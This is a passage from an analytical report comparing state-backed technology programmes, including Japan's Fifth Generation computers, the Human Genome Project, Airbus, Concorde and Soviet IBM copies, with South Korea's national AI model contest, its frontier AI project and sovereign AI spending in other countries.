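| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A billion-dollar project here is one that would cost at least $1 billion today if it took the same share of GDP. Since AGI will probably be expensive, the researcher also tried counting each of these projects three times:

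(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

A second adjustment, for politics, put the estimate at about 30 percent if the United States and China spend the next ten years in a cold war, and 20 percent if those years are peaceful. The researcher found no clear decline in government control over time, but the US share of research spending among seven large economies fell from about 52 percent in 1961 to 39 percent in 2020, though the data were patchy.

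Contractors finished 1.67 of the 7.7 government-controlled technologies, or 22 percent. The researcher counted a technology as the government's own work if the people who completed it worked mainly for the government, and put the Manhattan Project's staff in this group. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the work companies did along the way, and it may seem low compared with the roles of DuPont and Grumman.

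### What the count can and can't show

The samples are very small. If the 27.5 cases were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the overall government share would be about 15 to 47 percent. For the eight expensive projects, it would be about 14 to 69 percent. If one of the three expensive government projects had been non-government instead, the government share of expensive projects would be 25 percent, almost the same as for cheap ones.

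The results also depend on disputed judgements. A critic pointed out that the airplane counted as 0 because the Wright brothers worked independently, although aircraft makers worked under heavy government direction during the Second World War. Human genome sequencing also counted as 0, even though the US government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. Changing both to 1 would raise the overall share from 28 to 35 percent.

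The critic added that by the Wright brothers' standard, AI could never be a government technology, because academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement. The researcher replied that nobody knows which step towards AGI will matter most, so it is reasonable to count both early inventions and later development. That is fair for a rough estimate, but it means the 28 percent combines answers to different questions.

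Some important technologies are missing, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter jet. The comparison of war and peace is also nearly a comparison of 1914 to 1991 with all other years, so other changes between those periods could explain part of the difference. The researcher called the work exploratory and did not offer it as a precise forecast. Its results are close to the workshop's 34 percent, but Anderson-Samways contributed to both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

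More data of the same kind wouldn't show how well governments do compared with companies, because the list includes only technologies that succeeded. Suppose a government controlled three out of ten successful technologies and companies controlled the other seven. The government's share would be 30 percent whether it succeeded more or less often than companies. If it had started six projects and companies had started 70, its success rate would be 50 percent and theirs 10 percent. If it had started 60 and companies had started 14, its success rate would be 5 percent and theirs 50 percent.

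A government can also control a technology without having outcompeted anyone. It may have been the only one willing to pay for it, as with the atomic bomb, or it may have taken over the companies that could have competed.

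## Government programmes that competed with private firms

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no private rivals, but some later government programmes did. In the 1980s Japan tried to develop a new kind of computer while IBM and others kept improving conventional ones. The Human Genome Project raced the company Celera to sequence the human genome, and European governments spent decades helping Airbus compete with Boeing. Each lasted more than ten years, so they are also better tests of sustained funding than Manhattan or Apollo.

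### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The ministry had already helped Japanese companies succeed in steel, cars and computer memory. According to a Japanese account of the planning, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), Japan had spent years catching up with foreign computers, and MITI now wanted it to develop leading technology of its own and accepted that this would be risky. MITI's committees met more than 100 times between 1979 and 1981 before they settled on a design.

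The design relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and a rule that defines a grandmother, the computer can infer that Anna is Clara's grandmother. The planners thought future computers would mostly make inferences like this, and they wanted many processors to make them at the same time, whereas ordinary computers had one processor that worked one step at a time.

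The goal was a 1,000-processor prototype that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. A typical workstation of the time could perform about 100,000.

MITI paid for the whole Fifth Generation Computer Project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in 1992. A new institute called ICOT ran the work, mostly with researchers on loan from Japanese computer companies. In 1991 it had 90 members, and another 500 people worked for its contractors.

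The budget was small for a project that aimed to change the direction of computing. IBM alone spent about 370 billion yen on research and development in 1982, nearly seven times what the project spent over 11 years.

The money was also less certain than a ten-year plan suggests. MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the finance ministry. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, funding was to depend on achievements, and the institute wrote its detailed plans for each stage only at the end of the previous one. On paper, this resembled the staged funding that people now recommend for AI.

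ICOT built most of what it had promised. By 1992 it had its own workstation, programming language and operating system, and five versions of a parallel machine with about 1,000 processors between them. On some problems, such as proving theorems, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. Kahaner's figures imply that each processor could make about 200,000 logical inferences a second, so all 1,000 together could make up to 200 million, which is within the target range.

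But ordinary computers had become much faster too. ICOT's main programs ran only on its own machines, so it spent two more years adapting them to ordinary Unix computers, as Uchida (1994) describes in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*. On a computer with a commercial Digital Equipment chip, the adapted software reached 3.7 million LIPS, about 18 times the speed of one ICOT processor. If the tests were comparable, which is uncertain, 54 such computers could have matched the speed of all 1,000 of ICOT's processors.

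The number of gates (basic switching circuits) on a chip was quadrupling every three years, or growing about 100-fold in ten. Customers got much of the benefit by buying a newer computer and running their old programs on it. ICOT's machines offered a larger gain, but only when programmers could divide a problem among many processors and rewrite the program in a new language. Commercial chip makers could also spread the cost of each design over far more customers.

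In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* (1992), the Swedish computer scientists Haridi and Sundström wrote that computing had clearly shifted to general-purpose hardware since 1985 and that ICOT "was not flexible enough". ICOT therefore had about seven years to move its software to commercial machines. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign reviewers considered the uncompetitive hardware the main failure, but thought they overlooked the computer scientists ICOT had trained. About 30 of the project's researchers moved to major universities in its last years.

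The staged plan did not prevent the mistake. Reviewers who check only whether a team has met its own technical targets can approve a machine that nobody will buy. At the end of the project, a MITI committee rated the research highly but concluded that companies could not turn it into products within a few years. MITI withdrew most of its support only after the planned period had ended, cutting the budget from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993 and the number of people on the project from 590 to 90.

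People disagree about whether the project was meant to compete. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that MITI never intended it to make Japanese industry more competitive and mainly wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world. But Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited ICOT in 1982, described it at the time as part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry. The United States, Britain and other European countries evidently saw it as a threat, since they soon set up computing programmes of their own. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) found in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research* that the project had spread useful knowledge, but they doubted that it was a good model for others.

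The planners were right that parallel computing would matter, and today's AI chips depend on it. They were mostly wrong about AI, because the leading models now learn from huge amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules. ICOT had eleven years of funding, which was enough time to finish its plan, but it did not correct its choice of method.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a US government programme, and Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China also took part. It aimed to find the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. In May 1998 Craig Venter, a geneticist who had worked on the public effort, set up Celera Genomics. He planned to finish within three years and sell access to the results.

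The public project broke DNA into pieces about 150,000 letters long, worked out where each piece belonged and then read the pieces. Celera read millions of short fragments from random places and used computers to fit them together. Celera's method was quicker but made assembly harder.

Celera also used the public project's data. The project's leaders had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to post new sequences online within 24 hours, where Celera could download them. Celera planned to release its own data only every three months. When public scientists objected, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

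In the paper announcing its results, Celera reported that its own fragments covered the genome 5.11 times over on average and that adding the public data raised this to about eight. Fragments that fall at random and cover the genome *c* times on average miss a fraction of about e^(−*c*), so the public data would have cut the missed fraction from 0.6 percent to 0.03 percent, or from about 17 million letters to 1 million. The real benefit differed from this estimate because the public data did not cover the genome evenly and some stretches are hard to read or place. Scientists from the public project later argued that Celera's assembly had depended heavily on their work, which Celera's scientists denied.

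A few months after Celera's launch, the public project brought its completion date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001, close to Celera's deadline. The project's leaders asked for more money to speed up the work. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) reports that many observers thought Celera had caused the change in schedule.

Officials gave other reasons for the earlier date. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* credits better technology, experience from pilot projects and the work of foreign partners. NHGRI, the US agency in charge, described the new plan as the result of a year and a half of consultation, which must have begun well before anyone had heard of Celera. Two of the project's leading scientists already believed by 1996 that it could finish before 2005, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's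 data-sharing rules. Celera probably influenced the decision to publish a rough draft more than it influenced the new completion date, because the project had previously aimed for a nearly perfect sequence.

The two sides eventually shared the credit. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* describes how the White House, with an election approaching, pressed them to settle their differences. On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced the working draft alongside Venter and Francis Collins, who led the US public effort. Both teams published their drafts in February 2001.

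Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by the time it declared its sequence complete in April 2003, it had covered every gene in Celera's draft. Its sequence became the lasting reference. Celera had charged companies large fees for its data and required them to negotiate licences for any products based on it, but it could no longer do so once data on the same genes was free.

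Williams studied how much Celera's restrictions had held back research and diagnostic testing in the meantime. The restrictions applied to 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study, about 6 percent. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

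Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also checked whether research on the same gene increased after the restrictions ended, and whether genes that Celera controlled for longer had worse results. These tests suggested that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, even though everyone knew they would end by 2003. The estimate excludes any benefit from Celera speeding up the public project, which Williams accepts could have outweighed the harm.

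A government can therefore ruin a private rival's business by giving away an equivalent product. This worked against Celera partly because the human genome stays much the same, so a sequence that arrived two years late was just as useful. A national AI project could likewise release an open-weight model, but a model two years behind the frontier would be a much weaker substitute. Rivals could also study anything the project published while keeping their own methods secret, much as Celera did.

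### How Airbus caught up with Boeing

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of French and German aircraft makers, and Spanish and British companies joined later. European governments wanted a lasting place in the market for large airliners, which the American companies Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated. Europeans had built good airliners before but had rarely sold enough to recover the cost.

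The governments supported Airbus mainly with launch aid, which is a loan towards the cost of developing a new plane. Airbus usually repaid the loan through a fee on each plane it sold. If a plane sold badly, the governments lost part of their money.

Even a fully repaid loan can include a large subsidy. Suppose a government lends $4 billion without interest to develop a plane and gets it back in ten yearly payments of $400 million, starting in the sixth year. If a bank would have charged 8 percent a year, those payments are worth about $1.8 billion on the day of the loan, so the subsidy is $2.2 billion. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the plane fails and nothing is repaid, the loan is worth about $1.3 billion. Launch aid often carried some interest, which made the subsidy smaller than in this example.

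A new aircraft maker needs help for a long time because it learns by building planes. A common rule of thumb is that the labour needed per plane falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles. If the first plane takes *a* hours of labour, the *n*th plane takes

*a* · *n*^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ *a* · *n*^(−0.32)

A newcomer building its 100th plane needs almost twice as much labour as a rival building its 800th, because the rival has doubled its output three more times (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). When the newcomer reaches its 800th plane and the rival its 1,600th, the newcomer needs only 25 percent more labour per plane. In this case, the newcomer's disadvantage shrinks if it can stay in business.

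Airbus had a slow start. Its first plane, the A300, entered service in 1974, but Airbus received no new orders for more than a year in the mid-1970s. In 1977 the American airline Eastern borrowed four A300s for a six-month trial, then ordered 23. The A320, which followed in 1988, used computers to carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Later Airbus models had similar cockpits, which made retraining pilots cheaper for airlines. Airbus was also willing to use suppliers outside Europe, and the A300 flew with engines from the American company General Electric.

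Airbus first delivered more planes than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Boeing regained the lead in 2012 and lost it again in 2019.

| Year | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 305 | 281 |
| 2012 | 588 | 601 |
| 2018 | 800 | 806 |
| 2019 | 863 | 380 |

From 2015 to 2024, Airbus delivered 7,043 planes and Boeing 5,312. Part of this lead came from Boeing's mistakes with the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Decades of government support had kept Airbus in a position to benefit. The weaker American companies had already left the airliner market, since Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

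### What Airbus cost and gained

Estimates of what Airbus cost governments vary a lot. Gellman Research Associates, a consultancy working for the US Department of Commerce, estimated in 1990 that governments had committed $13.5 billion to Airbus, or about $26 billion with interest at commercial rates. The US government was in a dispute with Europe over the subsidies, so it had an interest in a high figure.

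Economists have also studied whether Europe gained overall from Airbus. A new competitor can lower prices for airlines and take profits from foreign companies. But it also splits production among more companies, so each gains less experience and planes cost more to make. In a 1988 study of the A300, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman found that airline customers gained and the United States lost, while the result for Europe was ambiguous. In Gernot Klepper's 1990 model, the efficiency lost by dividing production outweighed the gains from competition.

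Damien Neven and Paul Seabright reached a more favourable conclusion in 1995. They estimated that Europe would earn a reasonable return on Airbus, mostly by taking profits from American companies. Airlines gained less than one might expect, partly because McDonnell Douglas would have competed more strongly with Boeing if Airbus had not existed.

All three studies came out before Airbus took the lead, so they may understate its commercial success. They also depend on guesses about what the market would have looked like without Airbus. A government that funds a national AI model would find it just as hard to show that it had got its money's worth, even if the model sold well.

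A 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited launch aid to a third of a plane's development cost. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated in 2004 that prices of wide-body planes rose by almost 4 percent after the agreement, which suggests that part of the subsidy had been passed on to airlines through lower prices. They also predicted that the A380, Airbus's planned double-deck plane, would take more sales from other Airbus planes than from Boeing's 747.

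The A380 was a commercial disappointment. Airbus started the programme in 2000 with an expected cost of €9.5 billion, but built only 254 planes, including three for testing, before ending production in 2021. Governments had lent money for the A380, as they had for more successful planes. Even after decades of experience, Airbus and its backers could still misjudge which planes would succeed.

### The dispute over Boeing's subsidies

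Boeing received government help too. It developed the 707, its first successful jet airliner, alongside a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. European officials argued that military contracts and NASA-funded research supported Boeing much as launch aid supported Airbus.

The United States and the European Union brought cases against each other at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004 over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. In 2010 a WTO panel found that Airbus could not have launched its planes as designed and at the times it did without launch aid. A separate panel found in 2011 that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion in subsidies, including NASA research and state tax breaks. Appeals changed parts of both rulings but left their main conclusions in place.

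WTO arbitrators later allowed the United States to impose penalties on up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the European Union on about $4 billion of American trade. These sums reflect the estimated harm to each side's trade, so they do not measure the subsidies each company received. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the resulting tariffs for five years.

Airbus therefore competed with a company that also had government support, and Airbus's subsidies probably helped Boeing's supporters argue for that support in Washington. Similarly, if a European state's AI project began to threaten the leading American labs, the US government might give those labs more orders, research money or protection.

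### Concorde and the Soviet copies of IBM

Britain and France built Concorde together before Airbus delivered its first airliner. They signed a treaty in 1962 to develop the plane, which flew at about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to cost £70 million, but by 1976, when it began carrying passengers, the cost had reached between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase.

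Concorde worked, and could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. When it first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held 74 options to buy it. Only the state airlines of Britain and France exercised any of them. Concorde carried about 100 passengers, burned a lot of fuel and was so noisy that many countries would not let it fly at supersonic speed over land. Boeing's 747 was slower but could carry about four times as many people. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, six of them for development and testing. British Airways eventually made a profit from flying Concorde, but did not have to pay back the development cost.

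The treaty contained heavy penalties for cancellation, which Britain had asked for. When a new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, those penalties would have made leaving very expensive. This is an extreme case of a soft budget constraint, because the two governments had made it almost impossible to stop paying. The US government was also funding a supersonic airliner, to be built by Boeing, but Congress ended the funding in 1971 before a prototype had flown. Having to request money every year makes long projects difficult, but in this case it probably saved American taxpayers a great deal.

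The Soviet Union tried a safer approach with computers. By the late 1960s, its ministries had developed several families of machines that could not share software or equipment. Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. Copying would give the country a common standard and let it use the many programs already written for IBM's machines. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop one of the country's own designs instead.

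The Soviet Union and allied countries eventually made more than 15,000 of the copies, which did useful work in ministries and factories. But production began only in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries and two years after IBM had announced its next family, the System/370. The Soviet bloc copied that too and remained behind. Its computers also sold poorly outside the bloc, partly because the metric pin spacing on Soviet chips did not fit Western equipment.

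Critics blamed the decision to copy IBM's computers for ending original Soviet work on computers, but it can't be the only reason Soviet computing lagged. The country was also slow to replace its own designs, and kept the BESM-6, a respected design from 1965, in production for 19 years. Its chip factories lagged behind Western ones, and Western export controls kept it from importing many computers. Those controls also meant that Soviet ministries could rarely choose an IBM machine, so the 15,000 copies are poor evidence of what users would have preferred.

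### Four ways to compare the cases

The table compares all five cases on how fast the target moved, whether people could check success, whether the state was also the buyer, and whether support depended on results.

| Case | Speed of the target | Could people check success? | Was the state the buyer? | Did support depend on results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Fast | Speed was easy to check, usefulness was not | No | Partly, but on technical results |
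| Human Genome Project | Fixed | Yes, by checking the sequence | It paid for the work and gave the result away | Partly |
| Airbus | Slow | Yes, through sales | State airlines bought some early planes, but most buyers were independent | Loan repayments did, but new aid continued |
| Concorde | Speed was fixed, but airlines' needs changed | Flight was easy to check, demand came too late | Yes, through state airlines | Hardly, because of the treaty |
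| Soviet copies of IBM | Fast | Yes, by running IBM's software | Yes | Hardly |

The two clearest successes had targets that changed slowly or not at all. An airliner can stay in production for decades, which gave Airbus time to learn and to sell improved versions of the same plane. The Fifth Generation project and the Soviet copies had to catch up with commercial computers that kept improving, and neither did. Concorde met its technical target but failed because few airlines wanted to buy it.

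Measuring success helped only when people measured the right thing. ICOT and Concorde's engineers could measure how fast their machines were, but they could not tell from this what customers would pay. Airbus learned that from airlines, many of which could buy from Boeing instead. If a national AI project wants to win the market, its funders should probably give more weight to what customers choose when they have alternatives than to test scores.

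Selling to state buyers made it easier to keep Concorde and the Soviet computers going, but it also removed the most useful warning of a problem, which is customers refusing to buy. The Human Genome Project had no paying customers, but scientists could compare its sequence with Celera's and decide which to use.

None of the five programmes had funding that depended strictly on results. The genome project came closest, at least for its early sequencing work. The laboratories that won its pilot grants in 1996 got two years of funding, and a third only if they performed well, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*. Airbus's backers shared in the gains and losses on each plane, but they kept supporting new ones after disappointing sales. A funder that had judged Airbus by its orders in 1976 might well have closed it. Airbus was the biggest commercial success of the five, so strict conditions can't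 be essential.

### A selected sample

These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often such programmes succeed. Far fewer people have heard of the Dassault Mercure, a French short-haul airliner from the 1970s that received government money and sold to only one airline. Quaero, a search-engine project that France and Germany announced in 2005, never became a serious competitor to Google. A list that includes Airbus but omits such projects makes state support look more successful than it is.

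Airbus is the only one of the five projects that clearly won a large commercial market. Even if the five were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. The cases are therefore more useful for understanding how state projects succeed and fail than for estimating how often they succeed.

### Which case is most like AI

The Fifth Generation project is probably the closest comparison for a state that wants the most capable model. In both cases, a government chooses a technical approach years ahead while private companies keep improving theirs. AI also moves faster than computer hardware did in the 1980s. A quadrupling every three years is about 1.6-fold growth a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training compute.

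The difference in scale weakens this comparison, because ICOT was tiny beside IBM, whereas a large state could spend more on AI than any single lab. ICOT also tried to replace commercial hardware, while a national AI project would almost certainly buy the same chips as the labs and use similar methods. It would therefore avoid ICOT's mistake, but it would still have to increase its spending to keep up with the labs.

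Many Europeans call for an "Airbus for AI". Aircraft manufacturing and frontier AI both have enormous development costs and only a few leading companies, and customers in both have reasons to want a second supplier. Airbus also showed that several countries can share the cost and that a latecomer can win after decades of losses. But airlines keep planes for 20 years or more, while frontier models are surpassed by newer ones within months. An AI project that followed Airbus's timetable would have to develop many generations of models before it took the lead, and each would have only a short time to earn money.

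The race to sequence the human genome is a better guide for a government that plans to give its model away. For a government that only wants to meet its own needs, the Soviet copies of IBM computers may be the most relevant case, since followers in AI can also learn from a leader's products. But a ministry today can often download a good foreign model for free, whereas Soviet ministries could not get IBM computers so easily.

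## National AI programmes outside China

South Korea has tried harder than most countries to build a leading AI model. In June 2025 its government launched a contest between Korean companies and promised to drop the weakest after each stage. This is much like the staged funding people recommend for national projects. Little more than a year later, officials decided the contest was not enough and announced a second, far larger project. Most other governments have invested in data centres, while the United States directs and buys from private labs that already lead the field.

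### South Korea's contest

Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams for its national AI model project and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It planned to narrow the field to two teams.

The teams had to train their own models. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, and a startup called Motif Technologies won the vacant place. The rule against borrowed components tested whether Korean companies could train a model themselves, but it also ruled out adapting an open-weight model, which is the cheapest way to get a good one.

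Four teams reached the second evaluation in August. The ministry gave up to 40 points for test results, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The ministry said this put it 10th in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, explained that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application.

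Under the scoring, a team could lead on tests and still come last overall, because only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on tests, while the gaps were 5 points on users' ratings and 2.4 on experts' assessments. Such scoring is reasonable for choosing software for hospitals and offices, but a government that mainly wanted the most capable model would probably not have dropped Motif.

A target of 95 percent may also be further from the frontier than it sounds, because small errors add up over long tasks. If the leading model gets 99 percent of steps right, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake 82 percent of the time, while a model with 95 percent of that accuracy does so 29 percent of the time.

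The ministry lent each surviving team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, a 100-day training run on that many chips would use about

1,000 × (4.5 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is slightly less than GPT-4's training compute. The companies could add their own chips, but the state's contribution was tiny by 2026 standards.

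### The change of plan after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos and reported that the model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Korean officials said this had moved the competition into a different phase. The ministry was already drafting its 2027 budget, and a lawmaker later said it had sent a draft to finance officials on May 29.

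Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By late September the press was reporting that the ministry might cancel the final round. Bae denied this and argued that the country should pursue frontier AI as well, and that industries also need models chosen for cost, speed and security.

Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that American and Chinese models had already been advancing when the contest began. "What was lacking was our strategy," Han wrote. This criticism seems mostly fair. Frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year for five years, so a fixed allotment of chips was always likely to look small by the end of the contest, though nobody could have predicted Mythos in detail.

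### The frontier project

On October 2 Ryu announced a separate project in which the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for shares. Participating companies must find matching private funds, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

| | Foundation model contest | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | March 2027 (planned) |
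| Target | At least 95% of leading models' performance | Close to China's best open-weight models |
| Chips from the state | About 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubins |
| State's stake | None | Shares for 4.7 trillion won |
| Method | Teams compete and the weakest leave | Resources go to one main effort |

Most of the money is for chips. The September budget plan set aside 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 Vera Rubins and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The 3.85 trillion won is about $285,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

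The project has "frontier" in its name, but its aim is closer to an adequate model. Vice Minister Ryu told reporters on October 2 that it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies that have enormous capital, as 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. He thought that with matching private money, Korea could come close to China's top open models, and that a model that good could solve a great many problems.

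The computing figures support Ryu's caution. A Vera Rubin chip can do about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in the eight-bit number format, so a 100-day run on all 10,000 would use

10,000 × (1.75 × 10¹⁶) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly 40 times what 1,000 B200s could do, and slightly more than xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. But if frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2027 will be roughly 40 times bigger than that.

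Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, said the plan would draw 5 trillion won from the government and 11 trillion from companies, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The 16 trillion won total is about $11.8 billion, or what Anthropic spends on operations in two months at its third-quarter rate.

The choice of target is a more awkward problem, because Korean ministries can already run China's open models on their own computers. If the project only matches those models, its extra value would have to come from better Korean, greater trust, the skills its engineers gain, or protection in case China stops publishing its best models. Ryu described the model as a national security and strategic asset, which suggests that protection is the main purpose. Test scores can't show whether that protection is worth several billion dollars, though it may well be.

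The National Assembly approved the money on December 2 as part of a 9.4 trillion won AI budget for 2027, about 85 percent more than in 2026 (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and choose where to invest around February, when the contest's third evaluation ends (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). If the budget stays flat while the leading labs keep raising theirs, the project will fall further behind each year even if it is run perfectly.

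### Criticism of the two tracks

Korea now has two national programmes for building general AI models, and critics think one is enough. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies will use the frontier model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University would consider upgrading the existing models, and warns against paying twice for the same datasets. Choi also points out that the sovereign model contest began as an attempt to build a frontier model, and that the frontier will be different again next year.

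The ministry says the two tracks meet different needs. The contest will shift towards models for particular industries, while the frontier project will deal with cybersecurity and hard scientific problems. The two finalists can join the frontier project or keep developing their own models.

This answer is partly convincing. A factory that needs to spot faulty parts may well prefer a small, cheap model, but the contest's finalists would still have to beat the free open-weight ones. Choi's point about datasets is easier to address, since the government could let both programmes use any data it buys.

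Other critics worry about favouritism. At a National Assembly hearing in October, Park warned that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a privileged monopoly, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. Bae answered that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. Increasing the number of chips per company from about 1,000 to 10,000 or more could have looked like a gift to particular firms, so the ministry decided to hold a separate competition and buy shares instead of giving grants.

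Buying shares would give the public part of any profit, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment before it goes ahead, which gives someone outside the ministry a chance to object. However, a government that owns part of a company also has a reason to protect it. Bae has said that the project must succeed and that failure could have serious effects on the whole economy. This will make it hard for him, as minister, to close the project if its models disappoint.

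The companies in the contest told Ryu that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. They probably know better than anyone what 1,000 chips can do, but they also had an interest in recommending pooling, since they could expect to be included. If Korea combines its best teams, it will no longer be able to compare them with each other, though it can still compare the result with foreign open models.

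### Finding users for Korean models

A good Korean model could still have few users. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because they struggle to win other buyers without a sales record. Ko wants public bodies to buy commercial services and build as few chatbots as possible themselves, because a free government chatbot could take customers from the companies the government is trying to help.

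The South Korean government's 2027 plan includes 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a programme to offer the whole population chatbots and agents that run on Korean models. Groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will provide them. Officials expect the money to pay for renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs and to support 10 million users a day. With that many users, the programme would cost 25,000 won, or about $18.50, per daily user for the year.

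Public use of the Korean service could be a better test of Korea's models than any of the contest's evaluations, because Koreans can still use ChatGPT or Claude instead. If millions choose the Korean service and keep using it, the models are probably adequate for everyday tasks, although part of the attraction would be that the service is free.

Korea also pays for models with a narrower purpose. In September 2026 it chose a group led by Naver Cloud to develop one for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The project let the state keep using Naver's skills even though the company had failed the national contest eight months earlier.

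### What other governments are building

Korea is unusual in spending so much on a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. It found that 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres, up from 62 percent in the previous six months (CNAS 2026). Data projects made up another 5 percent, leaving at most 15 percent for models. An earlier edition, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, put models at 32 percent of all projects and counted more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

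Infrastructure is a sensible choice for a state that expects to use models developed by others. A data centre can run a Chinese open model this year and a French one next year, whereas a national model may be out of date within months. But a data centre's chips also age, and most come from American companies.

**The Gulf.** The United Arab Emirates had an early success with Falcon 180B, which its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023. The model led a popular ranking of open models for a time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud. K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

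The Emirates have since concentrated on building data centres and buying shares in AI companies. G42 is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to run, and MGX, a state-backed investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI. In Saudi Arabia the state-owned company Humain offers an Arabic model called ALLaM and is also building data centres. Both countries need American permission to import the best chips. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

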